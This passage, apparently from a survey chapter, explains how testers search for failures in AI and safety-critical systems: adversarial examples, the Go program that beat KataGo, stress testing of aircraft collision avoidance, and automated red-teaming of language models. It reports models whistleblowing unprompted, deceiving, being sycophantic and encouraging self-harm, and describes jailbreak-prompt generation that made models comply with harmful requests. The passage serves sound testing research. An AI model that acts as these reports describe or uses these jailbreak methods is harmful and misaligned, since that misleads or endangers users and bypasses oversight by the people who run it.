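Both explanations are therefore partly right, and which one applies depends on the size of the change. The smallest attacks mostly exploit quirks of one network, while almost all attacks at the size RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10 exploit patterns that the other networks have learned too. Lowering the cut-off from 0.10 to 0.01 reduces the share of the smallest attacks that exploit one network's quirks from 64.3% to 23.1%. The method also assumes that patterns shared by several copies of a network come from the data, but they could come from the copies' shared design.

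The two kinds respond to different repairs. Slightly cropping, rotating or recolouring an image restored the right label for about 86% of the attacks built to fool only one network, but 95% of ordinary PGD attacks still worked after the same changes. A training method that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its parameters cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but did not increase the size of the change needed to exploit the shared patterns. Training the same design again on the same data is unlikely to help with these patterns, because the new network will probably learn them too.

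### Proving that no failure lies nearby

Even if many attacks on an input fail, another might succeed. A *certificate* is a proof that no change to the input up to a stated size alters the model's label. Cullen and colleagues describe several ways to obtain one.

*Interval bound propagation* follows a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Suppose a classifier computes 2a − 3b from two pixel values and answers "cat" if the result is positive. If an attacker can set a anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and b anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2, the result must lie between 2(0.4) − 3(0.2) = 0.2 and 2(0.6) − 3(0.1) = 0.9. The result is always positive, so no allowed change can alter the answer. In a deep network the ranges widen at every layer, and engineers have to train the network specially to keep them narrow. The method takes too much time and memory to be practical for large models.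 A quicker method limits how fast the network's output can change, but it works with fewer network designs and often guarantees the answer only for smaller changes to the input.

*Randomised smoothing* works with almost any classifier. The program adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If that label wins clearly, a small change to the original image cannot overturn the vote. The certified radius is

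r = (σ/2) × (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>B</sub>))

where σ is the spread of the noise, p<sub>A</sub> is a cautious low estimate of the winner's share of the vote, p<sub>B</sub> is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 and p<sub>B</sub> = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. Because the shares come from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty. It also applies only to the vote, and not to the original classifier's answer on a single image.

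The radius of 0.64 applies to the whole change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over all of them, 0.64 allows each value to move by less than half of one level out of 256. The certificate would cover every change of that size, but not most of the attacks that RobustBench considers.

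Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates of this kind do not make a model secure. A certificate proves that the label stays the same for nearby images, not that the label is right. If someone has altered a picture of a stop sign so that a car's classifier reads it as a speed limit, the classifier may issue a valid certificate for "speed limit", because all the neighbouring images get that label too. A program that gave every image the same label could certify all of them. Standard certificates also rarely cover other kinds of change, such as rotating the image. Attackers who can see the certificates learn which nearby images are not worth trying, and a company that relies on the guarantee may neglect other protection.

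These objections concern how certificates are used, and the proofs still hold. On a test set with known labels, a tester can count the images that the model labels correctly and certifies. For those images, the certificates prove that no failure exists within the radius. This goes beyond what Dijkstra thought testing could do, though only for small regions around chosen inputs. Once the model is in use, nobody knows the right label in advance, and a certificate doesn't show whether somebody has already altered the image.

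### An opponent trained to beat one program

Researchers also optimise text prompts against language models and have trained programs to beat one particular opponent at a game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. They try to surround territory, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacking program could only make legal moves, so every input was valid, and the final score determined whether KataGo had failed.

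KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. The program can play directly from these suggestions, at about the level of a top-100 European player. It can also look ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising sequences of moves one position at a time. Each position it examines is a *visit*. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at a few hundred visits per move.

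Programs like KataGo normally learn by playing against themselves, so both sides improve together. Wang and colleagues instead froze KataGo and trained a separate attacker against it, using only the attacker's own moves. Because the attacker's network started with random parameters and would have lost nearly every game against the full program, it first played early, weak versions of KataGo from the program's public training history. It moved on to a stronger version once it was winning more than half of its games. In the second of the two attacks, later stages of training also let KataGo look further ahead.

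The researchers also had to change the tree search. In ordinary self-play, a program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense because the opponent is a copy of itself. An attacker that did this would prepare for replies that KataGo would never make. In the modified search, the attacker chooses its own moves in the usual way but draws KataGo's replies from KataGo's network. The attacker must be able to run that network on any position, but it doesn't need access to the network's parameters. The simplest version ignores KataGo's look-ahead. A more exact version runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns, but if KataGo uses 4,096 visits per move, each simulated reply takes about 4,096 times as much computation.

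The first attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. Its training used about 20 days of computation on one graphics processor, 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker secured one corner and scattered a few weak stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the attacker passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer scoring rules, KataGo got no points for areas that still contained enemy stones.

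KataGo had trained on these rules, and the researchers had set it to play by them, so its losses were not just a dispute over scoring, even though human players would normally agree to remove such hopeless stones before counting. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% after its last move but won only three. A small amount of look-ahead prevented most of the losses. At 16 visits per move, the attacker won only 8% of games even with its more exact search.

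### A patch and a second weakness

Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo's code that stopped it from passing until its only remaining moves were inside territory it could not lose. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, but the rule created a new weakness. In some Go standoffs, whichever side moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. The patched program could not pass, and a second attacker learned to set up these standoffs. The second attacker consistently beat the patched KataGo but lost to the original.

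When the researchers repeated the main attack against the patched program, they found a more serious weakness. The new attacker builds a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. In most of these games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. A beginner could have found the moves to save the ring.

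| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No look-ahead | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The results against the original program show that the patch did not cause this weakness. The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. More look-ahead helps KataGo, but at ten million visits a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer.

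The second attack took much more compute than the first, about 2,200 processor-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 4.7% of KataGo's compute, won 64.6% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, and a version trained with 7.6% won 94%. The rest of the training, nearly half of the total, added less than two percentage points to the win rate at that setting. New attackers also beat later repaired versions of KataGo, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

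### Why the attacker is not simply a better player

The attackers beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, but they are not stronger players overall. One of the researchers, a novice, beat both attackers. Over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, the second attacker earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. KataGo beats professionals, who would easily beat a player of that rank. The attacker also did best with between 128 and 600 visits per move, whereas a strong player would normally gain from looking further ahead.

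The evidence about the cause is less complete. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that such programs struggle to judge groups of stones that connect to themselves in a ring. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by a single stone, which determined whether the ring was closed. The network's internal activity differed sharply in a few places in one layer, but earlier layers showed no similar pattern. When KataGo's developers later trained it on ring positions, its activity changed in the same places. These findings support Wu's explanation but don't show how the network misjudges a ring.

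### Transfer to other programs and to people

The second attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The attacker was at a disadvantage in these games because its search predicted KataGo's replies rather than its actual opponent's.

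One of the researchers, an expert player, did far better by studying the attacker's games and then using the method without a computer's help. The expert won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo that somebody else had set up. The expert also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a professional unbeatable. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

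The expert could adapt each move to the opponent, so the weakness did not depend on one exact sequence. Several programs share this weakness, and people can describe it in a sentence: the programs misjudge large groups that form a ring. By contrast, invisible pixel changes may fool several networks without anyone being able to describe what those networks have in common.

### The chance of meeting such an input without a search

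The KataGo attack proves that a failure exists and gives an upper limit on the cost of finding it, since a better method might need less computation. Its win rate says very little about how often KataGo fails against ordinary opponents. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, measured how much this kind of result depends on the way someone chooses the inputs. They trained small models to continue records of chess games and counted a failure if the model made an illegal move at any point in a game. For one model, which had learned from ten million games of random legal moves, they chose its opponent's moves in three ways:

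| How the opponent chose its legal moves | Games with an illegal reply |
|---|---|
| The move that the model itself found most likely | 17.2% |
| At random | 67.3% |
| The move that made an illegal reply most likely | 97.2% |

The opponent made only legal moves, and the model was the same throughout. The first two methods ranked in the opposite order for a different model, trained on 16 million human games. That model made an illegal reply in 28.7% of games when the opponent played the model's favoured moves, and in 10.7% when the opponent moved at random. So random inputs aren't a neutral substitute for ordinary use either. None of these percentages is the failure rate against human players.

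For KataGo, the indirect evidence suggests that the failure was rare before the attack. Ring-shaped groups seldom arise in normal games, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of the professionals and enthusiasts who had used the program since 2019 had exploited either weakness. But this low rate depended on opponents not trying to build rings. After the researchers published their games, any competent player could learn the method, and KataGo's chance of losing came to depend on how many of its opponents had learned it.

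## Searching a simulator for the most likely failure

The program that beat KataGo looked for any legal moves that would win, however rarely an ordinary opponent would play them. This kind of search is less useful for testing a car or an aircraft, because almost any vehicle will crash if everyone around it behaves badly enough. For example, no software could prevent a collision with an oncoming driver who swerves across the road at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing therefore searches a simulator for the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) set out the method and used it on a system that keeps aircraft apart.

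### Disturbances as moves

The simulator contains the system under test and its surroundings. A *disturbance* is anything in the surroundings that varies by chance, such as a gust of wind, an error in a sensor reading or a pedestrian's next step. The tester supplies a probability p(x<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) for each disturbance x<sub>t</sub>, given the state s<sub>t</sub> of the simulation at that moment. The search picks one disturbance at each step, like a player choosing a move, and the system under test responds as it would in use. The aim is to

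maximise p(x<sub>0</sub> | s<sub>0</sub>) × p(x<sub>1</sub> | s<sub>1</sub>) × … × p(x<sub>T−1</sub> | s<sub>T−1</sub>), where the final state s<sub>T</sub> is a failure

The search learns by trial and error which moves bring the most reward. The reward has three parts:

- log p(x<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) for each disturbance along the way
- a large fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is how narrowly the system escaped, such as the closest distance between two aircraft

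Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most likely one gets the highest total. The distance d helps early on, before the search has found any failures, because it measures how close each run came to failing.

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian crossing, the simulation has three steps, and the bonus is 100. The table compares an uneventful run with two routes to a collision.

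| Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Probability | Sum of logs | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits (0.9) | Waits (0.9) | Sprints into the road (0.001) | 0.00081 | −7.1 | +100 | 92.9 |
| Pedestrian walks out briskly (0.2) | Sensor misplaces her (0.1) | Sensor misplaces her again (0.1) | 0.002 | −6.2 | +100 | 93.8 |
| Pedestrian waits (0.9) | Waits (0.9) | Waits (0.9) | 0.729 | −0.3 | −2 (missed by 2 metres) | −2.3 |

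The search ranks the sensor errors above the sprint because they are about 2.5 times as likely. Without the bonus, the uneventful run would have the highest total. The bonus is the same for a gentle bump and a fatal crash, so the search doesn't account for how bad a failure is.

### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace a system called TCAS. Both systems track nearby aircraft and tell pilots when to climb, descend or level off. A run counted as a failure if two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

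The researchers received ACAS X as compiled software whose internal state they could not see. Their search therefore chose *seeds*, the numbers that start the simulator's random number generator. Each seed determined the next disturbance, which in these tests was how the pilots flew when not following an instruction. Replaying a list of seeds recreated the encounter exactly.

The search built a tree of seed sequences with a version of Monte Carlo tree search, the method KataGo uses to look ahead. When it returned to a point s that it had visited before, it either tried a new seed or chose the known seed x with the highest value of

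Q(s, x) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, x))

Q is the average total reward of earlier runs through that seed, N(s) is the number of visits to the point, N(s, x) is the number of times the search has tried the seed there, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for seeds the search has rarely tried. Once a run left the tree, the simulator drew the remaining seeds at random.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with starting positions from a statistical model of US radar data, and found near-collisions in 18. They found 25 in another 100 encounters between three aircraft. Ordinary random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. Most of the near-collisions had several contributing causes, including these:

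- The two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the instruction sent the lower one climbing towards the other.
- An aircraft was turning or changing height so fast that little time remained.
- A pilot first did the opposite of the instruction and then complied.
- An aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated up or down towards another as they were about to pass.
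- All three aircraft received the same instruction, because the system settles who climbs and who descends one pair at a time. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

The 18% measures how often the search found a near-collision, not how often the system fails. When other researchers drew nearly six million encounters at random from the same statistical model, a later version of ACAS X had near-collisions in 0.017% of them. The search found no near-collisions in the other 82 encounters, but it may have missed some.

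### Failures that another system avoids

A maintainer replacing an old system wants to know where the new one does worse. *Differential* adaptive stress testing runs two copies of the simulation on the same seeds, one with each system. The search's reward includes the bonus if the new system fails and subtracts the same amount if the old one fails. If a system avoids failure, the reward subtracts its distance d for the new system or adds it for the old one. The reward also includes the log-probabilities from both copies. If the two systems give different instructions, the flights diverge, and the same seeds can then produce different disturbances.

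Lee and colleagues ran this search from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best sequences from each. With ACAS X as the system under test and TCAS as the baseline, 28 sequences from 10 starting positions contained near-collisions. With the roles reversed, 39 sequences from 22 starting positions did. The researchers highlight the 39% difference in the number of sequences, but several sequences from one starting position may be variations on the same failure, so the number of starting positions, which also favours ACAS X, is probably the better count. Neither count measures relative risk, but the large random simulations do, and in them the near-collision rate of ACAS X was 17% to 54% below that of TCAS.

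A designer can learn more from the individual encounters than from the counts. ACAS X tends to alert pilots later than TCAS. This avoids unnecessary alerts, but it sometimes left too little time when an aircraft was climbing or descending fast. In one TCAS failure, the system reversed its instructions while the pilots were still reacting to the first ones, and the aircraft crossed in altitude three times. The researchers reported their findings to the ACAS X team, and the results contributed to the case for certifying the system.

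### Crashes that the car could not avoid

Researchers then applied the method to self-driving cars. In a typical test, a simulated car approaches a crossing while the search controls the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that the search tended to return crashes the car could not have avoided, and the same kind of crash repeatedly. They addressed each problem with a separate change to the reward.

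To deal with unavoidable crashes, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that specifies, for example, how hard a car must brake once a gap becomes dangerous. A crash now earned the reward for a failure only if the car had broken the rules for more than a chosen share of the run. Under the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of crash. In one such crash, a pedestrian walked into the side of the passing car. Under the new reward, the car had broken the rules at some point in every crash, and for over a quarter of the run in most of them. In one, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian directly in front of it.

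To get more variety, the researchers gave each failure a bonus that increased with the distance between its paths and those of the failures already found. They tested this with two cars and two pedestrians, counted any approach within half a metre as a failure, and set the search to find 25 failures.

| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
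| Car fails to brake enough for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows the first too closely | 0 | 6 |

The ten new failures point to defects that an engineer could fix. But the search no longer looks only for the most likely failure, because an unusual crash can now outscore a likelier one. The rule about fault, by contrast, changes the judge's definition of a failure and keeps the preference for likely sequences.

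Searches can also produce behaviour that no real person would show. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, observe that earlier tests of ship collision avoidance could produce jerky, unrealistic tracks, with the other ship steering continuously towards the ship under test. Their search only chooses points for the other ships to sail through, and each point must take a ship closer to its destination. An earlier version controlled one ship and found only near-collisions, so they let the new version control two. They already knew that the system they tested can respond to only one ship at a time, so their experiment is better evidence about the search than about ship safety.

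### Whether the most likely failure limits all the others

In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) argue that the most likely failure is worth knowing partly because its likelihood is an upper bound on the likelihood of any other failure. This bound applies to each single sequence, and only if the search has found the real maximum. They also warn that the search can settle on a sequence that is only better than similar ones.

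*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019), an earlier driving study, shows that a search can miss the most likely crash. The study ran four search programs from the same 32 starting positions of a car and a pedestrian. The programs found crashes from 21, 29, 30 and 25 of the positions, and their best scores were −145.8, −139.4, −125.5 and −98.9 respectively. A score closer to zero means a more likely crash. When the fourth program could also start from positions in between, it found an even more likely crash, with a score of −91.7. Running only the first program would have set the bound too low.

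These scores also only approximate probability. They add up how many standard deviations each disturbance lies from its average, but under a normal distribution the log-probability falls with the square of that distance. Disturbances of 4 and 0 standard deviations have a smaller total distance than two of 2.5 (4 against 5), but the two of 2.5 are more probable because their squares add up to 12.5 rather than 16. A search that minimises total distance can therefore choose a less probable sequence.

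Even the true maximum does not limit the total. Suppose the most likely failure has a probability of one in ten million, and 9,999 other distinct failures are just as likely. The chance that one of them happens is 10,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. In general, if N different sequences end in failure,

p<sub>max</sub> ≤ P<sub>fail</sub> ≤ N × p<sub>max</sub>

where p<sub>max</sub> is the probability of the most likely failure and P<sub>fail</sub> is the total. With ten possible disturbances at each of 50 steps there are 10<sup>50</sup> sequences, so the upper limit is usually worthless. The lower limit is sound, because the system must fail at least as often as any one of its failures occurs.

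When disturbances such as turn rate vary continuously, every exact sequence has probability zero, so the search compares probability densities. Lee and colleagues give a density of 5.3 × 10<sup>−18</sup> for one near-collision. This density is useful for ranking encounters within the same model, but it is not the fraction of flights that end that way.

Calculating the total chance of failure requires adding up the chances of the individual failures. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) does this one step at a time. The chance of failure from a given state is the sum of the chances from each possible next state, weighted by the probability of reaching it. If a state leads to safety 90% of the time and otherwise to a state with a 1% chance of failure, its chance of failure is 0.1%. Searches for a single maximum tend to settle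 on one example, as *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) points out, so other researchers sample from the whole range of failures. *RADIUM* (2024) samples robot failures by both likelihood and severity, and finds a more diverse set than a search for extremes does. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a generative model to produce failures in proportion to their likelihood. On five test problems, its samples matched the true distribution more closely than those from the methods it was compared with. Language models need different methods for estimating the total.

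### The simulator and its assumed probabilities

These likelihoods hold only inside the simulator, which can miss some failures and make others look more likely than they are. In the ACAS X tests, the sensors had no random noise, and pilots always obeyed, five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after a later one. The search could not have found a near-collision caused by a noisy radar reading or by a pilot who ignored the system. The simulator also left out the effect of the early traffic alerts that pilots receive before any instruction, so Lee and colleagues think sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft are even rarer than their model implies.

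In the 2021 version of *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues say that testers get disturbance probabilities from expert knowledge or data. Small changes to these probabilities can change which failure is most likely. If the crossing in the three-step example is next to a school, a sprint into the road might have a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.001. The sprint route then has a probability of 0.0081, four times that of the sensor errors.

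The estimated probabilities also depend on the assumption that sensor errors are independent. The example gives the second error a probability of 0.1, like the first. If a sensor that has misjudged someone's position once has an 80% chance of doing so again, the probability of that route rises from 0.002 to 0.016. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a simulator can be accurate on average and wrong about extremes, and recommends checking the extremes before making any claim about safety. Checking them is difficult because there is little data on rare events.

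### Confirming a failure after the search

Some systems contain a learned simulator, called a *world model*, that predicts how an environment will change after a series of actions. A robot can use these predictions to choose what to do. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary starting conditions that lead to badly wrong predictions. They did not try to estimate how common those conditions are.

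The researchers' main test used PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block towards a goal. They listed 12,016 valid layouts of agent, block and goal, and let each search try 64. A layout's score was the average of the four largest prediction errors in eight runs with different random seeds, minus a penalty if little happened. Their program, BasinLens, uses a statistical forecast of where errors will be high and also tries changing one coordinate of the worst layouts found so far. It found a layout scoring at least 1.60 in 54.7% of searches, compared with 40.6% for a standard method that uses only the forecast and 10.9% for random choice. On Atari games, however, random choice or the standard method did best.

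When scores are noisy, a search that keeps the highest-scoring layouts will partly select ones that scored high by chance. If 64 equally difficult layouts each get a noisy score, the top one will look unusually hard. Shi and colleagues therefore fixed the list of selected layouts before retesting them on fresh seeds, and did not let the new results influence the search.

In a smaller set of 576 layouts, 24 of BasinLens's selections had an average error of 1.311 on fresh seeds, compared with 1.186 for the default layout, so the selected layouts were harder. But the layouts selected by random search averaged 1.292, and those selected by the standard method averaged 1.278. The three groups differ in size and make-up, so the comparison is rough, but it provides little evidence that a better search score means a worse confirmed failure.

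The researchers also tested the neighbours of the worst layouts by moving one coordinate one step on the grid. Across eight such neighbourhoods in a third set of layouts, the average error was 1.252, compared with 0.546 around randomly chosen layouts. These failures therefore cover small regions, which makes them closer to failure modes than single bad points would be. Replaying the seeds of an ACAS X near-collision cannot show whether the failure covers a region, because it repeats the identical encounter.

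Shi and colleagues ask authors to report five things about each failure:

- the valid input that triggers it
- the search budget
- the measure of prediction error
- the result on fresh seeds
- what happens on nearby valid inputs

The budget matters because a longer search usually finds a higher score, even if the model is no worse. None of the five fields records how often the input occurs in use or how much harm the error does.

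A further experiment suggests that the harm prediction errors do to planning needs to be measured separately from the size of the errors. The researchers compared plans based on the world model's predictions with plans based on the true simulator. On a scale where 1 means covering the whole distance to the goal, relying on the world model reduced progress by 0.44 in four layouts with high prediction error and by 0.47 in four with middling error.

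## Language models that search for failing conversations

In the driving tests, the search chose how pedestrians moved and which errors the sensors made. A chatbot's environment is mostly the person typing to it, and a second language model can play that person. According to *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026), Ethan Perez and colleagues showed in 2022 that one language model can write adversarial inputs for another on a large scale. Researchers have since trained models specifically to do this and built programs that hold whole conversations with the target model.

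### Training a model to write the prompts

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained investigator models. Given a response or a description of a behaviour, an investigator writes a prompt (the text a user gives a model) meant to make the target model produce it. The target in most of their experiments was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

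In the first stage of training, the researchers take ordinary prompts from an existing collection, record the target's responses, and train the investigator to reconstruct each prompt from its response. This teaches the investigator to write prompts on the right subject, but those prompts often fail to make the target give the intended response.

In the second stage, the investigator writes several prompts for the same response. A program calculates how likely the target is to give that response to each prompt, and further training on pairs of these prompts teaches the investigator to favor the higher-scoring one. This improves the scores but narrows the search. Some investigators learned mainly to ask the target to repeat the wanted text, which reveals little about the target.

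The third stage restores variety by repeating the second with a penalty for old strategies. The score for a prompt becomes

log p(response | prompt) − λ × log q(prompt | response)

where p is the target's probability of giving the response, q is the probability that the investigators from earlier rounds would have written this prompt, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 0.5. A familiar prompt works half of the time, and the earlier investigators would write it with a probability of 0.1, so it scores −0.69 + 1.15 = 0.46. A new prompt works only 20% of the time, but the earlier investigators would write it with a probability of 0.001. It scores −1.61 + 3.45 = 1.84, so the training now favours it. At the end, the researchers combine the investigators from all the rounds.

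They measured the effect on 4,096 passages that the target had written as continuations of web text. In the table, log-probabilities closer to zero are better, and higher entropy means more varied prompts.

| Investigator | Average log-probability of the passage | Log-probability with the best of several prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| First and second stages | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
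| All rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

The combined investigator's prompts are worse on average than the second stage's, but its best prompt is better. A tester who can make several attempts therefore benefits from the variety.

An investigator that had gone through the first two stages got Llama 3.1 8B to comply with all 50 harmful requests in a standard set. It wrote 25 prompts for each request, and the researchers used the one with the best score. They warn that the automatic judge sometimes counts a failed attack as a success. The same prompts worked against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger but now outdated model, for 26% of the requests. The rate fell to zero when the first stage used artificial conversations instead of real ones, so the transfer may have depended on human-written attacks in the real conversations.

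The method also works for behaviours that a tester can only describe. One investigator first looks for a response that fits the description, and another looks for a prompt that leads to that response. On 3,600 descriptions of common misconceptions, the full method got the target to support the false belief 85% of the time. The first stage alone reached 82%, so the later stages added little here. The judge was a version of the target. Some successes may not be factual errors. One prompt about vampires read like a scene from a horror story, and a model that continues the story has not necessarily made a mistake.

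### Behaviours too rare to sample

An investigator learns little if the behaviour almost never appears. Suppose one prompt produces a bad reply once in a million tries and another once in ten thousand. A few hundred replies to each will probably all be fine, so the investigator cannot tell which prompt produces bad replies more often.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, deals with this by calculating a *propensity bound*, which it describes on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses satisfy criteria written in ordinary language. The program samples replies from a modified version of the target that shows the behaviour more readily, then adjusts for how likely the original target would be to give those replies (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*).

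In the simplest case, every reply y from the modified model shows the behaviour. If p(y) is the original model's probability of giving that reply and q(y) is the modified model's, then

log P(behaviour) ≥ the average of [log p(y) − log q(y)] over replies y from the modified model

For example, suppose the modified model gives one of two bad replies, each half of the time. The original model gives the first with probability 0.0004 and the second with probability 0.0001. The ratios p/q are 0.0008 and 0.0002, and the average of their logarithms is the logarithm of 0.0004, so the lower bound is 0.0004. The original model's chance of a bad reply is at least 0.0005, so the bound is correct but slightly low. Sampling the original model directly would produce a bad reply only about once in 2,000 tries.

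A behaviour can be common even when the bound is low, because the bound can fall far below the true rate if the modified model words its bad replies differently from the original. An average over a few sampled replies can also be too high or too low by chance. The result applies to prompts that the investigator wrote, which real users may never send. The bound works well for guiding a search. Transluce used it to find previously unknown behaviours in several open models, including encouragement of self-harm in reply to ordinary-looking prompts.

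Counting is enough to estimate how often less rare behaviours occur. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a public catalogue from Transluce, lists more than 1,300 patterns of prompts that bring out unexpected behaviour in six open models. One model, for example, replied in Russian to an English question about ethics. The researchers sampled many replies to estimate how often each behaviour appears, and the rates ranged from about 1% to nearly 100%. These rates are elicitation probabilities, so they do not account for how often people send such prompts.

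### Petri and Bloom

Some failures appear only after several turns of conversation, or when a model can use tools such as email. Petri, an open-source program that Anthropic released in October 2025, searches for these failures with three models: an auditor, a target and a judge. A researcher describes a situation to explore in a *seed instruction*. The auditor then writes the target's system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), sends the user's messages, and invents tools and the results they return. It can also roll the conversation back and try a different approach. The judge scores the transcript for traits such as deception and excessive agreement with the user, so people can read the most worrying transcripts first.

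In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. The models' average scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores are more useful for comparing models on the same instructions than as absolute measures, and they are not failure rates. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that their absolute size depends on how many of the instructions give a model an opportunity to misbehave, which is largely arbitrary. Anthropic also acknowledged that 111 scenarios could not cover many unusual cases and that current models have limits as auditors.

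Some targets in the trial tried to report wrongdoing they found in a fictional company's files. To find out why, the researchers changed one feature of the scenario at a time. The targets reported less often when they had less freedom to act, the company's leaders were not involved, or the wrongdoing was less serious. But some also tried to report harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets. This suggests that the models were responding partly to a familiar kind of story, not only to the harm described.

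Bloom, a second Anthropic tool from 2025, starts from a description of one behaviour and writes its own scenarios. It has four stages:

- In *understanding*, a model works out what the behaviour consists of and why it matters.
- In *ideation*, a model writes varied scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and a system prompt.
- In *rollout*, an agent plays the user and the tools in each scenario. Anthropic runs these conversations in parallel.
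- In *judgment*, a judge scores each transcript, and another model analyses the whole set.

Anthropic uses these scores to calculate an *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that score above a chosen threshold. This rate differs from the elicitation probability of one fixed input because it also depends on which scenarios the program wrote.

Petri therefore suits a broad first look at a new model, while Bloom suits a closer study of one behaviour. Version 2.0 expanded Petri's set of seed instructions to 181 in January 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported in May that an independent non-profit had taken over development as version 3.0 came out. By then, Anthropic had connected Petri to Bloom so that a researcher could follow a broad audit with a deeper one.

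Other groups simulate users to study one kind of harm. Axios reported in *Study* (2026) that Transluce had simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But most still too readily helped with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been clear. A test that used only explicit statements would have missed these failures.

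Researchers can measure how much an auditing agent misses by planting a problem for it to find. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent solved such an exercise in 13% of its attempts. It often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Combining the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. Another agent, which builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, distinguished models with the planted behaviour from those without it in 88% of runs. Its errors mostly involved subtle or rare behaviours, which people are also most likely to overlook.

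### Altering how the target chooses its words

Bloom writes varied scenarios but does not adapt them to the target's replies in earlier attempts, so it finds few examples of rare behaviour. BLOOM-WILT, a 2026 extension, changes the rollout stage in two ways. First, the auditor runs each scenario several times and revises its strategy based on the scores from its earlier attempts.

The second change affects how the target generates text. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, drawing each at random according to a list of probabilities. BLOOM-WILT calculates this list twice, once normally and once after instructing the same model to show the behaviour. It then draws from a blend of the two lists, leaving out any word whose normal probability is below a set minimum.

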